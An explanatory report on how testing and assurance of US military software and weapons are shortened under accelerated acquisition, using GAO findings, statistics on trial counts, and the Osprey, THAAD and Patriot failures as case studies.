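# Testing and assurance shortcuts in military software built on accelerated schedules

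## How military software is checked and how its schedules are shortened

Armed forces depend on software to plot positions on a map, guide missiles, order spare parts and pass commands. Before troops rely on a new program, their service should have evidence that it works, is secure and is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers call both this evidence and the process that produces it assurance. Assurance takes time, and a military in a hurry may skip, postpone or reduce a check, assign it to someone with a stake in the outcome, or proceed despite a bad result. Any of these is a shortcut if done to meet a deadline.

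Much of the public record on shortcuts is American, because the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress and publishes most of its findings. The record mainly concerns the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

### From test plan to field

An Army brigade's staff might use an application that shows where friendly and enemy units are and sends the staff's requests for artillery fire to the guns. A contractor would write the code, and a program manager who works for the Army would run the purchase and be responsible for its cost and delivery date. The Army is buying a much larger system of this type, Next Generation Command and Control. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes it as four layers: applications, data, computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellite links that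 move the data.

The program office first draws up a test plan with a team of testers, setting out what they will test, when, and what counts as good enough. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, must by law approve the operational test plans for every "major" program, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). A program generally counts as major if it will spend more than $1 billion on development or $4.5 billion on procurement. The office also keeps a list of programs whose operational testing it oversees, including some that are not major. If the fire-request application is neither major nor on the list, its plan needs approval only from within the Army.

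The contractor's engineers then verify that the software does what its specification says. They run tests, analyze the code and occasionally use mathematical proof. The program office reviews the results. If defects remain, the program manager can accept the version anyway and schedule the repairs for later.

Developmental testing overlaps with verification but is broader. The contractor and government testers run the whole application, first in a laboratory and later with real radios, to find faults and measure performance, such as how many seconds a fire request takes to reach the guns with two hundred people logged on. The program manager decides what to fix. A more senior acquisition official, the decision authority, approves the move from one phase to the next and can let the program proceed despite poor results.

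GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes six phases of cybersecurity testing. Testers first read the security requirements, then map the ways an attacker could get in. Next, they look for known vulnerabilities with the program's cooperation, and then attack the application as an enemy would. The last two phases take place during operational testing. In the final phase, testers attack a unit that is using the system to see how well the unit defends itself and how the attack affects its mission. Department policy requires cybersecurity testing for every acquisition program, regardless of how fast it moves.

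An application that passes these tests still needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. To grant one, a named official must formally accept the cybersecurity risk. The official can refuse, or can approve the application with unresolved vulnerabilities, and a more senior official can take over the decision. The department has begun to change this approval process.

Safety reviewers ask how the application could injure or kill someone. It might show a friendly platoon in the wrong grid square, or resend an old fire request after the target has moved. Safety engineers list such hazards, rate each by severity and likelihood, and propose fixes. Some hazard usually remains after the fixes, and an official must sign to accept it. More serious hazards require a more senior official. A decision to proceed despite a known hazard, vulnerability or gap in testing is called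 a risk acceptance.

After the earlier tests have checked the application against its specification, ordinary soldiers use it in realistic conditions. This operational testing shows whether a tired staff with bad radio links can do its job with the software. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the program office, runs the test. For programs on the oversight list, the independent test office judges whether the test was adequate and reports its findings. Weapons and vehicles also go through live-fire testing, which measures how well they survive attack and how much damage they do.

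Last, the decision authority decides whether units get the application. Test reports inform this decision but do not bind it, so the decision authority can field a system even after the independent test office reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress that it fails in realistic use. This is reasonable in that someone has to weigh the new system's flaws against the old one's, and testers are not responsible for a brigade that goes to war with neither. But for several of these checks, the person who can set aside a bad result is also responsible for meeting the delivery date.

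### Ways to shorten the schedule

These steps are slow when done one after another. Major programs take an average of just over 12 years to go from program start to first usable capability, according to the 2026 assessment. In January 2020 the department tried to speed up acquisition by creating a framework of six pathways, each with its own paperwork and reviews. The major capability pathway is the traditional route. Three others are relevant to software built quickly.

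The urgent pathway meets an existing or emerging operational need in less than two years. The middle-tier pathway gives a program five years to develop a prototype that troops could use or to field proven technology. The software pathway is for software delivered in small, frequent releases. It relies on small teams of users, developers, cybersecurity experts, and developmental and operational testers. It has one branch for applications on commercial hardware and another for software inside weapons.

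The choice of pathway can change who reviews the tests. Federal law excludes middle-tier efforts from the definition of a major program, whatever their cost, so they are exempt from the rule that the independent test office must approve operational test plans for major programs. The office can still add them to its oversight list, but as of February 2026 it had listed only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times (2026). Staff of the test office told GAO they feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational testing requirements. They were describing a possibility, and they have an interest in their office's reach. GAO took the concern seriously enough to ask, in a June 2026 letter to Congress, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), whether the office needs an explicit requirement to oversee middle-tier programs.

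The five-year limit also causes trouble when a program starts before its technology is mature. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Such a program spends its five years developing the technology, and the tests at the end get whatever time is left. A short schedule is more feasible when the product mostly exists already. The F-15EX fighter, for example, entered with mature technology and moved to full-rate production within five years.

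The type of contract can also save time. Margaret Boatner of the Aerospace Industries Association told a June 2025 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Clearing the Path* (2025), that the ordinary federal procurement rules run to more than 2,000 pages, or more than 5,000 with the Defense Department's supplement. Under a flexible prototype agreement, which the law calls an "other transaction", the government and a company can set most of those rules aside and negotiate their own terms. But if the Army wants the contractor's test data, or access to the code for its own testers, it has to bargain for them.

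Another way to shorten a schedule is concurrency, which means producing or fielding a system while engineers are still developing and testing it. A little production normally precedes the final test, because operational testers have traditionally used the first units off a slow initial production line. Concurrency becomes risky when the military buys or fields in quantity before the results are in. The risk seems lower with software because a new version can replace a bad one overnight, though less so once a brigade has trained on the application and handed back its old system.

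Schedules also shrink without anyone choosing a fast one. In its 2026 review, GAO found that eight major programs had delayed events leading up to first use, such as the start or end of initial operational testing, without officially moving the date of first use by a similar amount. This left less time for the remaining steps.

### The push for speed in 2025 and 2026

On March 6, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway, previously an option for programs in a hurry, the preferred route for all software development in the department's weapon and business systems. He also made flexible prototype agreements and open calls for commercial solutions the default way of buying on that pathway. This change does not necessarily weaken testing. GAO found that the department's test policies for the software and urgent pathways matched the practices of leading companies more closely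 than its policies for the major and middle-tier pathways, where most of the money goes.

President Trump followed on April 9 with Executive Order 14265, telling Hegseth to submit a plan for reforming acquisition and to review the department's internal rules in order to eliminate unnecessary ones. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), issued in May, Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the independent test office and an end to its contractor support.

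The largest part of the reform came on November 7, 2025, when Hegseth announced a new acquisition system in a speech at the National War College. According to the department's press release, *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*, he issued three memoranda, on acquisition, requirements and arms transfers, alongside a longer strategy. *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform* (Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's alert to contractors, summarized the new guiding principle as "speed to capability." New portfolio acquisition executives would each be responsible for a group of programs and could make trade-offs between performance and schedule. Scorecards would rate the portfolios mainly by how long weapons take to reach the troops.

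The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* covers testing under two headings. Under "Modernize Test Infrastructure", the department promised more equipment, ranges and people, and more automated testing and simulation. Under "Reduce Test Oversight", it promised fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more people who actually test, and it returned oversight of most programs to the military services. Elsewhere in the strategy, it made the engineers who certify weapons accountable to program leaders and told them to help reduce the testing that certification requires. It also said it would delegate middle-tier approvals to the lowest level the rules allow and seek money for bonuses to managers whose risks succeed. Because such bonuses reward outcomes, a manager who skips a test and gets lucky would be scored the same as one who correctly judged the test redundant.

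Congress pushed in the same direction. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy, passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. MeriTalk reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees promised "the most significant acquisition reforms in a generation". Section 1801 requires the Secretary to make the acquisition system deliver capabilities "expeditiously" and cost-effectively. According to GAO, it also calls for putting users' needs first and basing the system on "direct engagement, experimentation, and iteration". Experimentation is a looser term than testing, since a program can learn a great deal from an experiment that has no pass mark and no independent evaluator.

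A Senate committee, in its report on the 2026 bill, asked GAO to examine the cuts at the independent test office. For fiscal 2027, a draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed regional test hubs and a central repository of test facilities that the services could share. It would also expand a demonstration of near real-time monitoring of weapon systems under section 228 of the 2026 act. The House bill as reported, in the copy on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, also has a section on deputy directors for the test office, which had lost its senior deputies in the 2025 reorganization. The hubs and the repository would add capacity but would not settle who must approve a middle-tier test plan.

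### The case for taking more risk

Hegseth gave the official argument in his November speech, which the transcription company Rev published as *Hegseth at National War College*: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a product costs too much or does less than the buyer asked for. Operational risk is the chance that troops meet an enemy without the equipment they need. Hegseth argued that a buyer who insists on certainty about a product leaves soldiers exposed for years while it matures. He would rather give them an 85 percent solution now than have them wait for a perfect one "endlessly undergoing testing". He called testing "early and often" essential at certain stages of development, but objected to "testing for the sake of testing".

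There is a good case for shorter schedules. Twelve years is a long time to wait for a weapon, and far too long for software. Hegseth said the old process often took more than 300 days to approve a single requirements document. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that when the United States had an uncontested technological lead, the main dangers in acquisition were overspending and moving faster than the forces could absorb, but that falling behind is now a much greater danger.

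Hegseth's exchange works only for checks that reveal little about how the system will behave in the field. If the Army drops a requirement that nobody needs, or buys a commercial product that may turn out to be a waste of money, the added risk stays in acquisition. But if it skips the test that would have shown fire requests vanishing when the network is busy, the fault reaches the brigade with the application and becomes an operational risk that the brigade does not know about.

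Program offices often blame delays on problems that surfaced in testing. GAO's view is that testing is usually the "canary in the coal mine" that first reveals that a program began with optimistic assumptions. If so, cutting a test saves less time than it seems to, because the problems still have to be fixed. Representative Suhas Subramanyam made a similar point at the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing, warning that poorly tested technology would bring further delays and costs. He also mentioned that many contractors in his Virginia district work with the test office.

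### Shortcuts and redesigns

The word "shortcut" covers five things that can happen to a check, and each leaves a different trace in the record. The examples come from the imaginary application.

| Shortcut | What happens to the check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Nobody does it | The program office cancels the test with jammed radios |
| Deferred | It moves to after the decision that needed its result | The brigade gets the application in June; the simulated cyberattack takes place in October |
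| Narrowed | It goes ahead on a smaller scale or in easier conditions | Twenty users log on in a test meant for two hundred |
| Made less independent | Someone with a stake in the date performs or judges it | The contractor grades its own test and the Army reads the summary |
| Overruled | It produces a bad result and an official proceeds anyway | Testers report lost fire requests and the Army fields the application |

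Officials take a shortcut when, to meet a deadline, they make a decision with less evidence than the normal process would have supplied, or go against the evidence they have. This is not always a mistake, because an official who fields a flawed application may know that the system it replaces is worse.

Testing can often be made faster without taking a shortcut. When a developer changes a line of the application, a server can rerun several thousand automated tests in minutes, while a team working by hand might need weeks. The program manager gets the same evidence sooner, and for every version. This is a redesign rather than a shortcut because the decision-maker still receives evidence at least as good, from people at least as free to report bad news, before the same decision. However, automated tests cannot show whether a tired staff officer will misread the map, so a program that uses them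 to justify cancelling the operational test has dropped a check.

Most of GAO's recommendations for faster testing involve redesigning the testing process. In integrated testing, developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, so the final operational test can be smaller because some of its evidence already exists. Some time can also be saved simply by sharing findings sooner. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share their findings until someone had signed the formal report, which delayed fixes. GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025, including bringing testers in early, testing in repeated cycles and collecting users' opinions throughout. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

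Other measures could strengthen or weaken testing. The Army's test command simulates its vehicle ranges on computers, which allows far more trials than the physical ranges do, including trials in weather that may not occur on the day of a physical test. These simulations add evidence if someone has checked them against reality, but otherwise they narrow the test. In its November strategy, the Department of War also proposed more self-certification and third-party certification for "mature vendors". Third-party certification may keep the check independent, but self-certification has the company that profits from early delivery vouch for its own product.

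Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division began testing the Army's command-and-control system in monthly events in August 2025, a good example of testing in repeated cycles. According to GAO, the Army's test command reported progress in all four layers of the system after an event in January and February 2026. It also judged the radio and satellite links resilient, although the event had not stressed them to full capacity. The Army left trials with degraded or denied communications for later events. That order is sensible if the results come in before divisions depend on the system in the field. If divisions get the system first, the Army will have deferred the test that most resembles wartime conditions.

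## Setting the test plan when the delivery date is fixed

A test plan specifies whether a hard trial, such as one with jammed radios, takes place before or after troops begin to depend on the system. It also sets the test conditions, the pass mark, the number of trials under each condition, and the time reserved for repairing faults and retesting.

For the imaginary fire-request application, the testers might choose three levels of load (20, 100 and 200 users), three states of the radio network (clear, weak and jammed) and two states of the unit (halted and moving). Sending 20 fire requests in each of the 18 combinations would make 360 in all. To pass, the application might have to deliver every request to the guns, with 95 percent arriving within 30 seconds. The testers also have to leave time to investigate failures, make repairs and retest. If requests vanish when 200 people are logged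 on, the contractor may need three weeks to find out why. The testers must then rerun more than the combination that failed, because a repair can break something that used to work.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the application loses a fraction p of the requests that soldiers send. Each request then has a chance of 1 − p of arriving. If each one succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that n requests in a row all arrive is (1 − p)^n. An application that really does lose requests at rate p can therefore pass a short test by luck. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the loss rate is below p need enough trials to bring the chance of such a lucky run down to 5 percent or less:

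(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

They take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a loss rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the testers need 299 requests without a loss. For 0.1 percent they need 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers and is easier to remember.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance that a system failing 1% of the time gets through |
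|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% or more | 97% |
| 16 | 17% or more | 85% |
| 150 | 2% or more | 22% |
| 299 | 1% or more | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more | practically zero |

Cutting the plan from 299 requests to 150 halves the work but doubles the loss rate that might go undetected when no requests are lost in testing. An application that loses one request in a hundred would pass the full plan one time in twenty, and the shorter plan more than one time in five.

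This zero-failure rule also means that a plan with exactly 299 trials and no spare time works only if no request is lost. If one is lost, the testers need 473 trials in total, with no second loss, to show a rate below 1 percent. If the contractor repairs the fault instead, the testers have a new version and, strictly, must restart the count from zero.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and a hurried test can easily violate both assumptions. Sending 299 requests in one afternoon over one good radio link is closer to repeating a single trial 299 times than to running 299 independent trials. Suppose the testers also drop the jammed radios from the plan, send 240 requests, and all of them arrive. The rule then seems to put the loss rate below 1.3 percent. But if a brigade at war faces jamming a third of the time, and the application loses half of its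 requests during jamming, the true loss rate is about 17 percent.

Even the full plan supports only a modest claim about any one combination of conditions. If all 360 trials ran without a loss and the mix of conditions matched real use, they would show that the average loss rate is below 1 percent. The 20 trials with jammed radios, 200 users and a moving unit would show only that the loss rate under those conditions is below 14 percent.

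### What goes first

Time for repair and retest is the easiest thing to cut because it comes at the end, and when a manager shortens the schedule, nobody yet knows which faults will need it. The number of trials is nearly as easy to cut because 150 successes seem almost as convincing as 299 in a briefing.

Tests under hard conditions are also at risk of being postponed, because they cost more, may be dangerous, and are the most likely to produce a failure. *Defense Acquisitions* (GAO, 2001) reviewed many weapon programs and found that a failed test could make a program a target for funding cuts, so managers had a reason to postpone difficult tests and limit open discussion of the results. A manager can therefore finish all the planned tests in easy conditions and report most of the testing complete while knowing little about how the software performs in the condition that matters most.

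If the date is still too close, the program can ask for a lower pass mark or a waiver, or replace a trial with a simulation. The V-22 Osprey program did nearly all of this within a few years.

### The Osprey's missing test conditions

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts the engines and rotors on its wingtips forward and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps planned to buy 360 of them to replace helicopters that were about 30 years old. Flight tests of the version meant for production began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind. The aircraft needed modifications and a lot of unplanned maintenance, and the program rearranged its tests several times to catch up.

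One series of Osprey test flights was meant to show how the aircraft handled at different speeds, weights and rates of descent, including those at which a rotorcraft can suddenly lose lift. The program cut the planned test conditions from 103 to 49, for what GAO recorded as "cost and schedule recovery", and pilots flew 33 of them. The 16 they did not fly were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavy aircraft, roughly the conditions in which an Osprey lands with a full load of Marines.

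The program postponed other tests until after operational testing, including tests to map the combinations of height and speed a pilot must avoid. It also proposed doing more of the testing in simulators. Navy reviewers objected that the contractor's simulation lacked the data to model a descent without engine power, and operational testers later found that the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control that a fast descent could cause.

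The aircraft then went into operational testing with known faults. The Navy's inspection board recommended going ahead with 40 serious deficiencies still open, including excessive lightning currents on the internal fuel lines, provided the Navy approved a plan to resolve some of them. The DoD Inspector General's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Aircraft* (August 2000) lists 22 major deficiencies that the Navy had excused from operational testing in September 1999 and would not correct and test before the full-rate production decision, due in December 2000. The waivers postponed the requirements to a later round of testing, most of it to be done by February 2002.

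The auditors blamed "the desire to meet milestones" and the fear that a delay would cost the program its funding. The program manager was trying to reach the production decision in October, two months early. The Navy replied that none of the 22 problems was major, although its own test team had called them major. It agreed to write a plan for fixing and testing them but had not yet done so.

### The two crashes of 2000

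One Osprey had already crashed by the time the auditors published. On the night of April 8, 2000, two of the aircraft approached an airfield at Marana, Arizona, to practice evacuating civilians as part of operational testing. The lead pilot began his descent late and came down fast. The second pilot descended even faster, trying to hold his place in the formation. He lost control about 300 feet up, while flying at 40 knots and sinking at more than 2,000 feet per minute. The crash killed all 19 Marines aboard.

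After the second crash, the Defense Secretary appointed two retired generals, a former head of Lockheed Martin and an aeronautics professor to review the program. Their Panel to Review the V-22 Program reported in 2001 that the aircraft had most likely entered a vortex ring state, in which a rotor that sinks quickly with little forward speed descends into its own downwash and loses lift. Adding power makes this worse. A helicopter in this state usually lands hard, but an Osprey can roll over because one rotor can lose lift before the other.

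The missing tests are relevant to this crash. Before it, developmental test pilots had flown ten test points below 40 knots, none with a descent rate above 1,700 feet per minute. After the crash, test pilots entered a full vortex ring state seven times, always below 40 knots and while descending at 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute. They also found that the Osprey gave less warning than most helicopters. Earlier tests could have provided this information. In a passage that GAO reproduced, the Navy's operational testers said the flight manual did not warn pilots strongly enough because developmental testing of fast descents was incomplete. The chairman of the review panel, retired Marine General John Dailey, told the House Armed Services Committee's *V-22 Osprey Program* (2001) hearing that the program knew the aircraft would fly safely up to its limit, "but we didn't know what it would do beyond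 that".

Testing the 16 missing conditions might not have saved the aircraft. The manual already warned pilots not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute below 40 knots, and the pilot was descending much faster than that. The warning was in the wrong section, under a heading about a different problem, partly because the Army and the Navy give "power settling" and "settling with power" opposite meanings and the engineer who wrote the warning had trained with the Army. More flight tests would not have caught this mistake. GAO's figures also do not show whether any of the 16 conditions included a descent steep enough to cause the roll.

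The two accounts also differ on why the testing stopped. GAO gave cost and schedule as the reason for cutting the handling tests. The panel wrote that the Navy ended its descent tests after the operational testers assured it that they could work within the 800-foot limit. Both explanations may be true, since the accounts may describe different flights.

Officials were slow to agree on what caused the crash. In July 2000 the head of Marine aviation blamed it mainly on human factors, according to the department's news service in *Chain of Errors Caused Fatal Osprey Crash* (2000). In 2016 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work reviewed the investigations and wrote that it was impossible to point to a single "fatal factor", as quoted in Fox News' *Pilots' widows say they're vindicated by new Pentagon letter*. Work accepted that human factors had contributed, but SpaceDaily's *Lawsuit seeks records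 regarding 2000 V-22 Osprey crash* also quotes him as finding deficiencies in the aircraft's development. The fairest reading is that thin testing left the crew without a warning they should have had, though nobody can know whether they would have heeded it.

The second crash, on December 11, 2000, had a different cause. An Osprey on a training flight in North Carolina lost pressure in a hydraulic line that a bundle of wires had rubbed through. The crew followed the manual and pressed the button that resets the flight controls. Because of a software fault, each reset sharply changed the pitch of the rotors, and the leak made one rotor respond more slowly than the other. According to Nextgov's *Corps cites software failure in Osprey crash* (2001), the crew pressed the button eight to ten times in 20 seconds before the aircraft stalled and crashed. All four Marines aboard died, and investigators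 found that the crew was not at fault.

This fault had been in the software for more than four years, and none of the 16 missing flight conditions would have exposed it. The review panel found that Boeing, which tested the flight controls, had never run the software in the laboratory with that particular hydraulic failure, and that in 1996 engineers had checked a set of failure cases only by analysis. The panel traced this to the laboratory's equipment and methods, and its account of the crash does not show that anyone skipped the tests to save time. The missing test is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than the cut from 103 conditions to 33, although it is more closely linked to the deaths.

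Flying more hours would not have been a practical way to find the fault either. The Navy's requirement allowed one catastrophic failure of the flight controls in 10 million flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate in flight would take about 30 million hours without such a failure, and Ospreys had flown 3,883 hours by the end of 2000. The program relied on analysis instead, as the industry normally does. Testing then has the narrower purpose of checking the assumptions behind the analysis, especially those about what happens when something breaks. In February 2000 another Osprey had a very similar leak just after takeoff. The pilot landed immediately on the runway without having time to press the reset button, so the program replaced the line but learned nothing about the software.

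The panel found nothing fundamentally wrong with the tilting rotors and recommended continuing the program, but with production cut to the minimum that would keep the factory going and the savings spent on fixing the design. It told the program to extend the descent and formation tests, and other deferred flight tests as appropriate, and to keep the fleet grounded until engineers had reviewed the software test cases. The program rescheduled the tests it had skipped to protect its date, with the fleet grounded and the production decision on hold.

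Other new aircraft have crashed too. The panel put the Osprey's rate of major accidents before it entered service at 77 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 79 for the F-14A, 61 for the F-18 and 50 for the F-16A. But those are fighters, and Osprey accidents had killed more people than accidents in all the other aircraft in the comparison combined. Dailey told the House hearing that "you can test forever" and that somebody has to decide when there has been enough, but acknowledged that, in hindsight, more testing would have helped. General James Jones, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, promised that the Osprey's return would depend on events rather than dates.

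### THAAD and the "rush to failure"

A thin test plan can disrupt the schedule it is supposed to protect, as happened with the Army's THAAD missile. THAAD, then short for Theater High Altitude Area Defense, destroys an incoming ballistic missile by hitting it. The interceptor missed in all six intercept attempts between December 1995 and March 1999.

After the first few failures, the heads of the Pentagon's test offices and of its missile defense organization asked for an outside review of THAAD and similar programs. A panel of 16 experts under Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, reported in February 1998. Government Executive's *Rush to Failure* (1998), named after the panel's best-known phrase, describes how the THAAD program had limited its testing to save time on a compressed schedule.

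The panel's most useful finding was that most of the failures came from parts that engineers usually consider low-risk. The guidance was the more obvious suspect, since hitting one missile with another is very hard. The causes were poor design and fabrication and careless checks on the ground. Because the program had cut cheaper tests, it discovered badly made parts in flight tests, which are very expensive. Each early failure also used up one of a handful of chances to learn whether the guidance worked, because the interceptor never got to attempt an intercept.

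The haste did not bring the missile any sooner, either. By May 1998 the program was four years behind schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service (1999), which also noted that GAO had advised Congress in 1997 to slow it down. The Welch panel, as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy, wrote that the perceived urgency had led to high risk and that the resulting test failures had delayed deployment. The panel also blamed a misunderstanding of the purpose of developmental testing. Managers who treat such a test as a demonstration rather than a search for faults will be tempted to move on after one success.

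Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the charge of undue political pressure unfounded in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure* (1998). He argued that the pressure came from the urgent threat of missile attack. He may well be right about the source of the pressure, but a real threat does not correct manufacturing defects.

The interceptor finally hit its target in June 1999 and again in August. The Pentagon then moved the program into a new phase of development, in which engineers redesigned the missile. It did not fly again until November 2005. By August 2019, the redesigned missile had hit its target in all sixteen of its intercept tests. This record fits the panel's diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because the program got both more time and a new design, and either could explain the improvement.

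Sixteen hits out of sixteen is an excellent record for an interceptor, but the zero-failure rule still puts the failure rate only below 17 percent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ballistic Missile Defense*, the Clinton administration was then proposing to decide on deploying a national missile defense after only three intercept tests. Even if all three had hit, the rule would have put the failure rate only below 63 percent. With so few flights, almost all of the confidence has to come from ground tests, component tests and simulation, which the THAAD program had neglected.

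### Test plans in 2025 and 2026

GAO reviewed the department's test policies in December 2025 and found that much of what auditors criticized in 2001 had not changed. Testers often join too late to influence the plan. Officials from nearly half the programs said they had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the document that lays out how a program will develop and buy its system. Some programs set up their test team only after the strategy was finished. The testers then have to fit their trials into dates that others have chosen.

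Programs also lose time when they bring testers in late. Air Force testers told GAO that getting a contractor's data and computer models had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation, because access depends on the contract's terms. Navy testers said that managers have little incentive to involve them early, and that many programs put off testing while they deal with other problems.

The department's replies were mixed. Its test officials agreed that asking testers for advice on acquisition strategies would be sound practice, but said that test policy does not govern those strategies. The change would have to come from the acquisition office, which agreed to make it. The Army and the Air Force each accepted all three recommendations addressed to them, although the Air Force maintained that its existing policy already covered much of two of them. The Navy preferred to wait for new department-wide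 rules on two recommendations and rejected the third, a written agreement on how users will give feedback throughout testing. It argued that its policy already requires programs to work with fleet operators. The Navy also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, which GAO said it had not meant to do.

GAO had finished its draft by June 2025, months before Hegseth announced the new acquisition system, so the review describes the policies in place before the reform. It also compares them with the practices of leading companies, which shows where the policies fall short but not how many faults reached the troops as a result.

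A test plan can also be at risk before anyone cuts it, because the program may start with immature technology. In July 2026, GAO counted 18 middle-tier programs that had done so. On a scale from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in use, GAO counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, or at level 6 for satellites. Some of the programs began at level 3 or 4, meaning that parts of the idea had worked in a laboratory. Of the eight such programs still on the pathway, seven still had immature technology.

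Since 2018, 11 programs have entered the middle tier without identifying their critical technologies, the new elements on which the whole system depends. The Army took seven years to identify those of the XM30, its planned infantry fighting vehicle, and then rated several of them immature. Testers have difficulty choosing test conditions or a pass mark for a technology that nobody has identified as critical. GAO recommended that programs on fast pathways either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed. However, GAO has not shown that these programs cut their tests.

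### Signs of a cut plan

A cut can be legitimate. The Osprey panel itself urged the Pentagon to reconsider whether the aircraft had to be able to land with both engines dead and its rotors turning freely, since pilots would rarely need to and the design was unlikely to get much better at it. A good cut comes with a reason other than the date. When the documents give no such reason, these signs deserve a question:

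- The list of things to test shrinks from one version of the plan to the next. Between 1995 and 1999 the number of critical questions about the Osprey's effectiveness fell from seven to four. One of those removed was about amphibious operations, in an aircraft for Marines.
- The program reports flight hours, or the percentage of testing complete, instead of the conditions it planned and the conditions it covered. The missing ones matter most when they cluster, as the Osprey's did at low speed and high weight.
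- The pass mark moves shortly before the test. Before the Osprey's operational testing, the distance allowed for a short takeoff on land went from 500 feet to 3,000.
- A waiver postpones a requirement until after the decision that depends on it, and no document gives a date, a budget and a responsible person for the repair.
- The operational test comes with a long list of forbidden conditions. Osprey crews could not fly in icing, practice air combat maneuvers or use the rescue hoist, and unmodified aircraft had to stay 25 nautical miles from lightning.
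- A simulation replaces a trial, and nobody has compared it with the real system in the conditions at issue.
- A claim of reliability comes without the number of trials, the number of failures and the version of the software that the testers used.
- The schedule goes straight from the last test to the fielding decision, with no weeks set aside for repair and retest. Such a plan assumes that the testers will find nothing worth fixing.

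## Verifying the software before troops depend on it

The contractor's engineers should find most faults in the fire-request application during verification, before any trial with soldiers. They need several methods, because each one misses faults that another would catch.

### What engineers check

A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself. For example, an engineer might run a function that converts map coordinates on a few hundred known positions and compare the results with the correct answers. Unit tests run in seconds and show which code is faulty, but they cannot detect mismatches between pieces that each work correctly alone, such as when one sends altitude in feet and the next reads it as meters. Integration tests find these mismatches by connecting the pieces, a few at a time and finally all together on the real computers and radios. An application with 20 parts has 190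 possible pairs, so engineers have to choose which connections to test most thoroughly.

Regression tests rerun old tests on a new version to catch repairs that break something else. In static analysis, a tool examines the code without running it and looks for mistakes such as a number too large for the space reserved for it. The tool can cover paths through the code that no tester thought of, but it raises many false alarms and cannot check whether the specification is right. A long British dispute over the Chinook helicopter's engine software was largely about this method. Simulation replaces the outside world with a model, so engineers can test the software against a thousand simulated enemy missiles without launching a real one. Tests at the limits of intended use run the software with the most users, for the longest time or with the worst input it is meant to handle.

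Some of these tests are much easier to skip than others when a program is in a hurry. The whole system can't be integrated until the last part arrives, and by then the schedule has usually run out. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, from the early 1990s, found programs that had left out system-level integration testing and others that had tested against inaccurate models. Engineers are tempted to skip regression tests because rerunning tests they expect to pass feels like a waste of time. Endurance tests are slow because the software has to run for the full period being tested, such as 100 hours. Unit tests are the safest from cuts because programmers write them as they go, but even thousands of passing unit tests don't show whether the whole system works.

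### The Patriot at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defense battery guarding the air base there did not engage the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

A Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then looks only inside a small window around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and tracks it. If the window is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the missile.

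The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To use that count in a prediction, the computer had to convert it to seconds, in effect by multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100...), much as one third is in decimal. The computer calculated with only 24 bits, so it had to cut the fraction short. GAO's figures match a fraction that stops after 23 binary places:

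838,860 / 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046

Each tick of the clock therefore came out about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, so the error after 100 hours was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred meters in that time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
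| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

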